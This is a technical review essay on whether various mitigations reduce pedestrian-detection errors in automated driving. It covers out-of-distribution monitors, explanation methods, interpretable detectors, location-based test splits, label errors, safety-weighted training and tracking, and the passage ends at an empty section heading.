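There is still a case for the older approach. Engineers can measure the detector's miss rate on familiar images before release and decide whether the rest of the car can cope with it, but they can't do this for conditions they failed to foresee. On this view, the monitor only has to reject images to which the test results don't apply, and other mitigations must handle the misses on familiar images. The argument is sound, but it justifies the monitor only as a mitigation for distribution shift, not for perception errors in general.

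For objects on the road, unfamiliarity and error also coincide more often. If the network has no class for a sofa, it cannot label the sofa correctly, so every alarm on a sofa is justified. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge this for new classes. A road-scene monitor also marks where the object is, so the car can use it as a second detector. Not every such error is dangerous, though, since the car will still stop for an overturned trailer that the network labels as a truck.

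Engineers who score monitors by the network's errors would have to repeat the comparison after each retraining, because each new version of the network has a different scope. They also need images with labels for both ordinary and unusual objects, which Shoeb and colleagues found lacking in 2025. *SAFe* (2026) reports results on a newer benchmark, ISSU, whose test images have both kinds of label. A team could use ISSU to count both the ordinary segmentation errors and the unusual objects that a monitor flags.

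### After the alarm

In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, an alarm cancels the classifier's answer. This helps little when a detector has missed someone, because there is no detection to cancel, so the car has to treat the alarm as a possible obstacle instead. But in Borg and colleagues' simulated car, the check for unfamiliar images runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, and an alarm prevents braking.

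If the car brakes on every alarm, it brakes needlessly 49,500 times and usefully 8,000 times in the first case in the table, a ratio of about six to one. In the second case, the ratio is almost twelve to one. Sämann and colleagues give unnecessary braking as an example of a vehicle-level failure. It can cause a rear-end collision, and here the car would brake needlessly about every two seconds.

Engineers could require alarms in three consecutive frames, which delays the response by 0.2 seconds after the first alarm. If frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or about one every 13 minutes, and a continuing miss would trigger three alarms in a row 51% of the time. But wet asphalt in low sun looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a false alarm it causes is likely to persist.

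Handing control to the driver also has a drawback, because people stop responding to a system that keeps alerting them for no reason. If a manufacturer tolerates one needless handover per 100 hours and each false alarm lasts 50 frames, the monitor may wrongly flag only 50 of the 3.6 million frames in that time, or 0.0014%. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it would have to stop somewhere safe instead.

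False alarms are less disruptive if the car responds more mildly, for example by slowing down. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 70 to 50 km/h cuts the braking distance from 24 to 12 metres and gives the detector more images before it is too late to stop. This would help if the detector finds a pedestrian late, but not if it never finds them.

The right response also depends on what the unfamiliar thing is. Shoeb and colleagues note that avoiding an animal differs from avoiding lost cargo, and that a pedestrian in an unusual outfit needs a response while a strange roadside billboard does not. They found little research on how these monitors affect a car's planning. Guérin and colleagues refer to *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which sets out a way to evaluate monitors together with the system around them, but the road-scene benchmarks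 still measure results on pixels and obstacles, not needless stops or collisions avoided.

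## Have explanation methods prevented any perception errors?

A monitor can flag an unusual image, but it does not show engineers why the detector made a mistake, so they do not know what to repair. Engineers use explanation methods to look for the reason. Willers and colleagues list these methods as the only mitigation for incomprehensible behaviour.

Some of these methods explain a network after training, for instance with a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on an answer. In others, engineers design the network to reach its answers through parts people can name, such as heads and legs.

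Suppose most pedestrians in the training images stand on zebra crossings, and the detector has learned to raise its score wherever it finds stripes. It will then tend to miss people who cross elsewhere. Researchers call such a shortcut a spurious cue. A heatmap protects these people only if four things happen:

1. The heatmap shows that the stripes raise the score.
2. An engineer notices this and recognises it as a flaw.
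3. The engineers change the data or the network, and the new version misses fewer people.
4. The improvement holds on streets that played no part in the repair.

If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the process would reduce misses on new streets for one flaw in sixteen. A detector built around body parts needs fewer steps, because training it to use body parts might lower its miss rate even if nobody reads an explanation.

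### How the explanations work

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and S is the network's score for a class. For each pixel, E is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. In the weighted-sum detector that tiny pixel changes could fool, it is simply the pixel's weight, plus or minus 0.000005.

Several methods modify this map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but averages the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer and highlights a coarse patch of the image. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp pictures by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines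 it with Grad-CAM.

Concept analysis starts with a concept, such as a head, instead of individual pixels. Engineers collect images with and without heads and look for a direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets. A method called TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class.

Most studies of explanation methods use networks that classify whole images. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to explain, so engineers have to pick a spot in the image and look for what kept the score there low.

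### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, which is more basic than any of the four steps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

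Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. One reason is that gradient-times-input gives zero importance to every pixel whose value is zero, so a shape on a black background keeps its outline whatever the weights are.

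An edge detector, a simple program that learns nothing from data, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. An engineer who sees a pedestrian's outline light up in one of these heatmaps may conclude that the network has learned what people look like, although a network with random weights would produce the same outline.

Some later methods pass the randomisation test. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), the heatmaps changed as the weights became random. They also passed a test in which the researchers deleted the most highly marked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers, whose accuracy fell steeply. The heatmaps of the image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also change with its weights. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that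 the randomisation test is only a necessary condition. A heatmap can depend on the network and still not reveal what is wrong with it.

### Looking for flaws that researchers planted

To test whether explanations reveal flaws, researchers need networks whose flaws they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks by planting cues in the training images, which were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

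They tested each network by adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes and counting how many switched to the class with the cue. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

When the researchers knew what to look for, both heatmaps and concept analysis could reveal the tag and the stripes, but the methods were less effective for the blur. This matters for detectors trained on simulated pedestrians, because a peculiarity of the simulator's graphics may be as hard to see in a heatmap as the blur was.

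An engineer who does not know about the cue may have only ordinary images without it. In tests on such images, none of the methods produced explanations that conclusively distinguished flawed networks from normal ones. The heatmaps also raised false alarms by marking the cue in networks that did not rely on it. An engineer who trusted such a heatmap would try to repair a flaw that the network does not have.

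Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the team's measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across types of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a second network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the reader network on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 60. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

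| Planted cue | Heatmaps | Most influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The explanations therefore contain information about the flaw, though Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot perceive it. Accuracy with heatmaps was only 0.59 to 0.69 for images that lacked the cue and came from other classes. Each reader learned from networks with one particular cue, so engineers using one on a real detector would have to know the cue already, or hope that a reader trained on stripes also recognises reliance on something else.

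### What people notice

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people can find the flaw. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, influential training images or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues.

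Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the network relied on the cue. The researchers found evidence that, with the warning, only concept analysis helped, and only for visible cues. They also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which heatmaps helped users no more than the most similar training images did.

Road engineers know more about their task than most of these participants knew about dogs, so they might do better. But the participants' task was probably easier in one respect, because the networks relied very heavily on the cue. The cue's influence would be harder to notice in a detector that gives people only slightly higher scores when they are on zebra crossings.

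### From a flaw to a repair

Explanation methods have had some successes. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used LIME, which marks the influential regions of an image, to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone who looks at the marked snow can see the problem. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Plumb and colleagues (2021) went further by introducing a method that identifies associations a network has learned, picks out the spurious ones and uses data augmentation to overcome the network's reliance on them. This links an explanation to a repair, whereas the experiments with planted cues stop before anyone retrains a network.

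Even a successful repair of this kind may not reduce the number of people a car misses. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are on zebra crossings, where the detector misses 1%, and it misses 10% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 1.9%. After retraining, the detector ignores the stripes and misses only 4% of people away from crossings. But the stripes were a useful hint, so it now misses 2% of people on crossings, and the overall miss rate rises to 2.2%.

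Engineers may still prefer the repaired detector, for instance if cars drive faster where there are no crossings. To decide, they need miss rates for both groups, which a heatmap does not show.

### Detectors that look for body parts

The most direct evidence on pedestrians comes from Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (University of Oldenburg, defended December 2025). Feifel built two kinds of interpretable detector and compared them with ordinary ones of similar design.

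His prototype detector learns four prototypes, which are typical patterns of internal values for the centre of a pedestrian. It scores each spot in an image by the distance between the internal values there and the prototypes. His concept detector also marks heads, torsos, arms and legs. Training moves its internal values for a head close to one reference point and keeps those for the background away from it. This detector keeps a box only if it has found at least one body part inside, so a person can see what supports each detection. The ordinary detector in that comparison also marks body parts, but training does not force its internal values into clusters.

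Feifel scored them mainly on clearly visible pedestrians in two groups, those within 24 metres and those between 24 and 48 metres away. He estimated that a car needs 24 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 48 metres from 50 km/h. For each group, he took the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds. The table shows the results in percent when only "ghosts", detections unrelated to any pedestrian, count as false alarms.

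| Test | Detector | Up to 24 m | 24 to 48 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real streets (Cityscapes) | ordinary | 1.16 | 3.07 |
| | prototypes | 0.16 | 3.66 |
| Simulated streets, MDLA backbone | ordinary | 2.71 | 1.95 |
| | concepts | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Simulated streets, HRNet backbone | ordinary | 3.24 | 1.79 |
| | concepts | 3.38 | 1.92 |
| Trained on simulated streets, tested on real ones | ordinary | 11.74 | 19.73 |
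| | concepts | 9.98 | 17.53 |

The prototype detector's apparent large gain at close range was measured on only 416 clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres. One missed person is 0.24% of them, so an average miss rate of 0.16% is possible only if the detector missed nobody at some thresholds. The average uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the score then depends on the small number that the software substitutes for zero.

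When every kind of false alarm counts, the score improved from 2.18 to 0.92 at close range but worsened from 5.07 to 6.89 further away. If these were ordinary miss rates, the detector would miss about five fewer of the 416 people nearby and twelve more of the 662 further away. The nearby people are in more danger, so the change could be worthwhile at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h the car also needs to detect the people further away in time.

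Chance may account for much of the difference. Feifel trained the ordinary detector twice, choosing the best version by the usual measure the first time and by his own measures the second. Its close-range score improved from 2.61 to 1.16, a bigger improvement than the prototypes brought. He evaluated each network after every pass through the training data and appears to have chosen which version to report using the same images as for the final scores, which would make all the scores somewhat optimistic. The tables also don't show how much the scores vary over repeated training runs.

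The concept detector was slightly better than the ordinary one with one backbone and about equal or slightly worse with the other. With the better backbone, Feifel also compared the two at fixed numbers of false alarms. At 0.1 ghosts per image, the concept detector missed 2.06% of nearby pedestrians and the ordinary one 2.26%. At one false alarm of any kind per image, the concept detector missed 1.92% and the ordinary one 1.73%. At both settings, the concept detector missed more people further away. Neither setting would suit a braking system on its own, since even 0.1 ghosts per image means about one every second.

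Named parts seem most useful when conditions change. In the last comparison in the table, where neither detector had trained on real streets, the concept detector missed fewer people at both distances. It also marked body parts more accurately. For people nearby, its average overlap was 60.07%, against 47.88% for the other detector. This benefit is plausible because a head in a simulator resembles a real one. Both detectors still did far worse than an ordinary one trained on labelled real images, which scored 0.24 nearby and 3.58 further away.

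Feifel then continued training the concept detector on unlabeled real images, which cut its scores to 3.09 and 9.27. But he did not report the ordinary detector's scores after the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from the real images.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Safety engineers do not claim that heatmaps alone prevent misses. Willers and colleagues write that explanation methods can support a safety case by making test results more meaningful, but cannot enable an analytical safety evaluation. If a detector misses ten cyclists, for example, heatmaps might show that the bicycles lowered the cyclists' scores. They also suggest using explanations to estimate uncertainty. If the network normally recognises pedestrians by their heads and torsos, an output based on the pavement deserves less trust.

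This defence is reasonable, but it works only if explanations differ between good and bad detectors. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a detector recognises pedestrians by their bodies, and then sees a heatmap that highlights the body. If a sound detector produces such a heatmap 95% of the time and a flawed one 90% of the time, the assessor should be 81% sure. If a flawed detector produced it only 20% of the time, the assessor should be 95% sure. Guided Backpropagation is close to the first case because its pictures hardly depend on the network, so they could make a safety case more persuasive without strengthening it.

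The experiments with planted cues support a narrower use of explanation methods, which is to confirm a flaw that an engineer already suspects. But the engineer can test for the flaw more directly by adding zebra stripes to some images, removing them from others and counting how many detections change. Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind to establish which of their networks were flawed. Editing images convincingly takes work, so a heatmap can still help the engineer decide which edits to try.

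Feifel makes a more ambitious argument. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, expects developers to trace each low-level requirement to the code that fulfils it. An ordinary network has no parts to which anyone could attach a requirement, whereas his prototypes and reference points can each have one. He also offers numbers as evidence that the parts work. For each body part, his measure of cluster quality is

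(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the distance from the part's reference point to the internal values for that body part, and b is the distance to those for the background. A value of 1 means perfect separation. On a strict version of the measure, the ordinary detector scored −0.19 and the concept detector 0.91.

This shows that the training produced the structure it was designed to produce. Despite that large change, the averaged miss rates on the same simulated streets rose or fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Cluster quality was therefore a weak proxy for misses, at least in this experiment.

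One of Feifel's statistical tests adds even less. It finds that correctly labelled pixels lie significantly closer to the reference points than random background pixels do. But the network labels a pixel as a head because it lies close to the reference point for heads, so this result was almost certain in advance. The test also leaves out the body parts that the network failed to recognise, which are the ones that matter for a missed pedestrian. His diagram of the safety argument lists robustness, uncertainty and the remaining detection errors as open.

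Named parts could help more if software checked them automatically. Schwalbe describes a rule that any pixel belonging to a head must also belong to a person. Engineers use concept analysis to find heads in the network's internal values, then look for heads where the network reports nobody. If the network registers the head of the woman in the dark coat but still scores her too low, the rule exposes the miss without anyone interpreting a picture. The rule cannot help if the network also fails to register her head.

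Schwalbe's slides present the rule as a check on new images before release and give no figures for it. Engineers could measure its value as they would any monitor's.

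## Do data rules, testing, retraining and safety-weighted training lower error rates?

Seven of the ten approaches in the table by Willers and colleagues are ordinary engineering work: collecting data, keeping training and test data apart, labelling images, testing the network, analysing the results, updating the network from field data and scoring it by safety. The clearest numbers are for keeping training and test data apart, which cannot by itself prevent any misses.

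### When test streets are also training streets

Willers and colleagues recommend recording test data on different days and at different locations from the training data. Public driving datasets often follow only part of this advice. They put each drive entirely in either the training or the test set, so the two sets don't share near-identical frames, but drives in both sets pass through the same streets. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 85% of the area in the nuScenes validation set also appears in the training set.

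This overlap matters most for online mapping, in which a network uses the car's sensors to predict lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) instead split nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, into training and test sets by location, so that almost no test image lay within 5 metres of a training image. It then retrained existing networks on the new training sets. These networks included MapTRv2, the best camera-based one on nuScenes. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) did the same with SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that detects objects, predicts a map and plans the car's path in one network.

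| Network and dataset | Measure | Original split | Split by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, nuScenes | map, average precision | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | map, average precision | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| SparseDrive, nuScenes | map, average precision | 55.1 | 22.3 |
| SparseDrive, nuScenes | objects, average precision | 41.8 | 32.8 |
| SparseDrive, nuScenes | collision rate of planned paths | 0.08% | 0.79% |

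The networks had partly memorised the streets. Lilja and colleagues show a network that drew a side road no camera could see. It used camera images from a single moment, so it can only have learned about the road from training drives through the same place.

The two columns come from different test scenes, so some of the difference could be due to how hard the scenes are. Poh and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. They trained each planner once on the original split and once on a split by place, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the original version scored 6.9 points higher where one of its training drives had passed within 5 metres. Elsewhere it scored 0.7 points higher, which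 could be chance. The original split therefore raised the planner's scores on streets it had trained on without making it a better driver in general.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, doubt that planners overfit to places. They left Pittsburgh out of the training data for a planner called DrivoR, and its score on a benchmark that includes re-rendered scenes did not fall. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. A planner without sensors also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so recognising streets probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The two teams used different planners and scenes, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether the drop would also appear in re-rendered scenes.

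Whether a model should be scored on new streets depends on where the vehicle will drive. A robotaxi that stays within a few districts may benefit from having memorised them, until the road layout changes. Poh and colleagues show a case where planners reproduced the labels of a familiar place although the cameras showed something else. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) presents the KITScenes dataset, which keeps test drives at least 50 metres from all others and has separate scenes where the road changed after mapping.

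### More images or more places?

A test set from new places can still improve a network by changing what engineers decide to do. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the split by place. A team that relied on the original split would therefore have paid to label more frames of streets it already had.

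This is also some of the best evidence on data acquisition strategies, and it favours collecting data in new places over collecting more frames. The comparison between datasets also supports this, though the datasets differ in other ways. Argoverse 2 covers 17 square kilometres and nuScenes only 5, and MapTRv2's score fell far less on Argoverse 2. Even Argoverse 2 doesn't cover enough for a network to perform as well in a new city as in the cities it was trained on. When Lilja and colleagues tested MapTRv2 on cities absent from training, its average score was 45.5 on Argoverse 2 and 21.4 on nuScenes.

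The performance gap between familiar and new streets also depends on how far the network maps. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images to the car's own sensor data, reports a modest gap for an area of 60 by 30 metres and a much larger one for 100 by 50 metres.

These results are mostly about road markings. The table's object row suggests that detectors also depend on familiar places, but it averages over all classes, so it doesn't show how many more pedestrians SparseDrive misses on a new street.

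### What wrong labels do

*Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation* (2018) gives an extreme example of how bad labels damage a detector. A pedestrian detector trained on simulated wireless-positioning labels, with a typical error of 1.32 metres, had an average miss rate above 70%, compared with 17.3% after training on clean labels. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) reports that artificially adding, deleting and shifting boxes in the training data lowers a detector's precision, and that combining these errors lowers it most.

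Human labellers are more careful than this, but they leave a lot out. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-label four well-known datasets, two of them of road scenes. Workers marked every object they could find and drew boxes around them, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each box. Experts checked samples of the images for objects that were still unlabelled. The table also shows how RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, scored against both the original and the new labels.

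| Dataset | Objects missing from old labels | Objects missing from new labels | RT-DETR on old labels | RT-DETR on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 38.2 | 42.5 |

Not all of the drop on KITTI comes from mistakes. The people who made KITTI deliberately left objects unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care", whereas Penquitt and colleagues counted everything visible. Most of the missing objects were also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the workers largely agreed, the missing labels amount to 2.4% of the original labels on KITTI and 3.6% on Cityscapes.

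Even so, the choice of labels can change which detector ranks first. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings stayed largely stable, but Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from fourth of six to first on KITTI. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore the kinds of objects its labels leave out.

The study measured how better labels change test scores. It did not retrain the detectors on the corrected boxes to see whether they had fewer misses. The only retraining was in preliminary runs that used the workers' split votes as training labels, which slightly improved calibration.

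Searching for suspicious labels, which Schnitzer and colleagues recommend for their train, is hard. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published tools that look for disagreements between a detector and the labels. All three did worse than listing the detector's false alarms in order of confidence. On Cityscapes, even that simple method found only 44% of the label errors at its best threshold, and 72% of what it flagged was not an error. The tools had performed well on artificial errors, so such results are a poor guide to how well they find real ones. None of these studies compares labels made with and without labelling guidelines.

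### Finding out why pedestrians are missed

In his master's thesis at Frankfurt, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) did the kind of error analysis that Willers and colleagues recommend. Working with Volkswagen in the KI Absicherung project, he trained six detectors both on the project's simulated images and on CityPersons, a set of real street scenes. He then plotted their performance against 21 factors, such as fog or distance, treating anyone more than 50 metres away as irrelevant to safety.

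Smajić judged by eye whether a factor made detection worse for reasons other than a shortage of training examples. He accepted 16 of the 21:

- When the edge between a person and the background was very weak, the share of people found dropped by about 50% on both datasets.
- On the simulated images, detection got noticeably worse once about 40% of a person was hidden, and collapsed beyond 90%.
- The densest simulated fog cut performance by more than half.
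- People cut off by the edge of the image were about 20% harder to find for detectors that work in one stage, and about 10% harder for those that first propose regions and then check them.

The results would help a team that wants to detect the woman in the dark coat. The 16 factors included the strength of a person's outline but not the overall contrast between the person and the background. On the simulated images, very bright people were harder to find than darker ones, so a team that only added pictures of dark clothing might be addressing the wrong weakness.

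However, the plots show only correlations. Detection was worst under a clear sky, which surprised Smajić, who suspects that something else varies with the sky. Distance, height in the image and number of visible pixels are also correlated with each other, so these three factors may largely measure the same thing. The real test set had only 500 images, compared with more than 145,000 simulated ones, so the curves for real streets are much noisier.

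Engineers can test a suspected cause of detection errors by changing the training data and counting the errors again. Smajić found that nearly all bounding boxes in the training data have the same proportions, and that detection was worse for people whose boxes were unusually wide or narrow. He suggests curating the data to fix this but leaves that, like the other repairs, to future work. His analysis therefore identifies a possible cause but doesn't show that correcting it reduces misses. Volk and colleagues did retrain and retest the detector in their rain study.

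### Updating from the field

Updating the network is the mitigation meant for new vehicles and rare scenes. Willers and colleagues give no figures for performance on rare scenes before and after an update, or for abilities the network loses in the process. The weather study that labelled new footage with SAM3 reports gains after further training, but fog and low sun are not rare scenes in this sense.

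Before any retraining, the car has to recognise useful images and send them in, and this step may limit the whole process. If the detector confidently classifies a pedestrian as background, it won't flag the image, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs won't flag it either if the scene looks ordinary. The cars would then mostly return images they had already marked as uncertain or unfamiliar. They could catch some of the missed images by also sending those taken when camera and radar disagree, or when the driver brakes although the software detected nothing.

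Retraining can also make a network worse at something it used to do well, and Sämann and colleagues recommended no method for this problem. Checking for it requires rerunning the old tests after every update. With regular updates, engineers would gradually tune the network to those tests, so the tests need new images from time to time.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

A safety-weighted loss changes what the network learns, whereas safety-weighted evaluation, such as Smajić's 50-metre limit, changes only the score that engineers look at. Earlier researchers gave more weight to certain classes, such as pedestrians, or to difficult examples. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to the part of each object nearest the car. If a detector places the back of a lorry 1 metre too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing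 it 1 metre too close makes the car brake a little early.

Liao and colleagues' metric, USC, multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of the true object that the predicted box covers in the camera's view. The second is a distance score that drops below 1 when the predicted box is farther away than the object. A box that covers 90% of a car and is 5% too far away scores about 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.86. They average USC with the standard nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties.

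In their earlier simulations, the combined score correlated much more strongly with the collision rate than average precision did (0.925 versus 0.699 in absolute value). It accounted for about 86% of the variation in collision rate between detectors, compared with about 49% for average precision. The combined score is therefore a better proxy for comparing detectors, but raising one detector's score may not prevent collisions, because detectors with different scores also differ in other ways.

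For training, Liao and colleagues use a modified intersection over union called EC-IoU. It gives each point of the true object the weight

ω = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α,

where both distances start at the car and α sets how strongly near points count. With P as the predicted box, G as the true one and W as the weighted area,

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / [W(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)].

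Suppose a car 4 metres long is 8 to 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. One predicted box is 1 metre too far away and another is 1 metre too close. Ordinary IoU is 0.6 for both. With α = 2, EC-IoU is 0.54 for the far box and 0.66 for the near one, and with α = 4 the scores are 0.47 and 0.72. Training with EC-IoU therefore pushes predicted boxes towards the ego vehicle.

The weighting makes little difference for pedestrians. When α = 2, the near side of the car in the example counts 1.56 times as much as its centre, but the near side of a person half a metre deep and 24 metres away counts only about 2% more. The loss also acts on the position of the box, whereas the detector needs to give the woman in the dark coat a higher confidence score.

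Liao and colleagues tested the EC-IoU loss on two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR. After ordinary training, they continued for six more passes through nuScenes with either the original loss or EC-IoU, and averaged three runs of each. The comparison is fair because both versions got the same extra training. The combined safety score rose from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR with α = 4. Average precision also improved slightly, from 46.86 to 47.62 for PGD.

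Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU as a metric for detectors that combine a car's sensors with sensors mounted at an intersection. With lidar alone, adding the roadside sensors improved average precision by 10.5 points when measured with ordinary overlap, but by only 0.7 points with EC-IoU. The combined system had fewer false alarms but tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. They suggest training with their loss to fix this, but leave testing it to future work.

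From the results with cameras and lidar together, Liao and colleagues estimate that roadside sensors could cut yearly collisions at a busy intersection from 5.48 to 2.67. They assume a correlation of −0.8 and convert it into 0.37 fewer collisions for each point gained in detection score. By the same formula, a gain of 15 points would eliminate collisions. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

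### Nearly 30% fewer collisions, on recorded drives

Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive with and without EC-IoU, changed nothing else in the training, and averaged ten runs of each version.

| Training loss | Collision rate | Detection score (NDS) | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.111% | 52.43 | 42.46 |
| with EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.086% | 51.68 | 43.15 |
| with EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.078% | 51.46 | 43.25 |

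The collision rate fell by 29.7% with the stronger weighting, while the standard detection score fell by about one point. An engineer choosing by the standard score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The study used ten training runs, far more than most studies in this field report, so a single lucky run can't explain the result.

But Poh and colleagues describe planning on nuScenes as an open-loop test, in which the planner proposes a path for each recorded moment and the recording continues regardless. A collision is a planned path that runs into another road user's recorded position. The planner's braking never affects what happens next, and nobody reacts to it. Löwens and colleagues point out that planners without camera input have done surprisingly well on nuScenes, using little more than the car's speed and the navigation command.

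The number of collisions is also very small. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples, so if each counted once, the ordinary version would collide in about seven and the improved one in about five. Repeating the training doesn't help, because all ten runs are tested on the same few difficult scenes. Poh and colleagues list a collision rate of 0.08% for SparseDrive with its ordinary loss on the original split, almost exactly what Liao and colleagues reached with the new loss. Two versions of the same baseline therefore differ by about as much as the improvement.

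The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of adding an overlap loss. SparseDrive originally learned box positions without an overlap loss, so adding plain intersection over union might have helped too. The lower rate at α = 4 than at α = 2 suggests that the weighting contributes something, but a version with α = 0, which is plain intersection over union, would have isolated its effect directly.

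On the split by location, SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.79%, about ten times its rate on the original split. The new loss lowered the collision rate by 0.033 percentage points on streets the network had mostly seen in training. Neither team tested whether the loss helps on streets the network had not seen.

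## Do the gains survive in a whole vehicle, and do combined mitigations add up?

The nearly 30% fall in collisions from safety-weighted training was measured on recorded drives, where the car's braking cannot change what happens next. In a moving vehicle, a detection starts a track, the track feeds a planner, and the planner's braking changes what the camera sees. A perception error can shrink or grow at each step. A car also uses several mitigations at once, and these can overlap or conflict.

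### What the rest of the car does to an error

A tracker links detections from successive images into one moving object. Engineers often make it wait before it reports anything, so that a false alarm in a single image has no effect. Suppose it waits until the detector has found the same pedestrian in three images in a row. If the detector finds her in each image with probability p, independently, the average wait is

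(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p)) images.

A ten-point improvement in the detector matters more when p is low. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the wait from 24 images to 14, which would prevent many collisions. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the wait from 4.8 images to 3.7. At ten images a second and 70 km/h, that saves about 2 metres of driving, which hardly matters to a car that has 28 images before it is too late to stop.

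Tracking can also enlarge an error. Placing a pedestrian half a metre too close is harmless when she is 30 metres away. But if the software makes that error in only one of two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the speed it calculates from them will be wrong by 5 metres per second, and the planner may treat a standing pedestrian as running. Averaging over more images reduces this error but delays the car's reaction when she does start to run.

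A tracker usually keeps following an object for a few images after the detector loses it, which covers short misses but also prolongs false alarms. If it does so for five images, a false detection in a single image can keep the brakes on for half a second and slow the car by 14 km/h.

Some safety cases avoid these complications by assuming the worst. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) combines a misperception rate of about 0.23 with a critical situation every 500 metres and a crash rate "conservatively" set at 1.0. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, these figures give about 0.0005 crashes per image, or 18 an hour. This is a cautious upper bound, but far too loose to describe a real car. Because the crash rate is fixed at 1.0, a better tracker or planner cannot change the result, so the calculation cannot show whether the rest of the car helps prevent crashes.

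### Fewer collisions with the same detector

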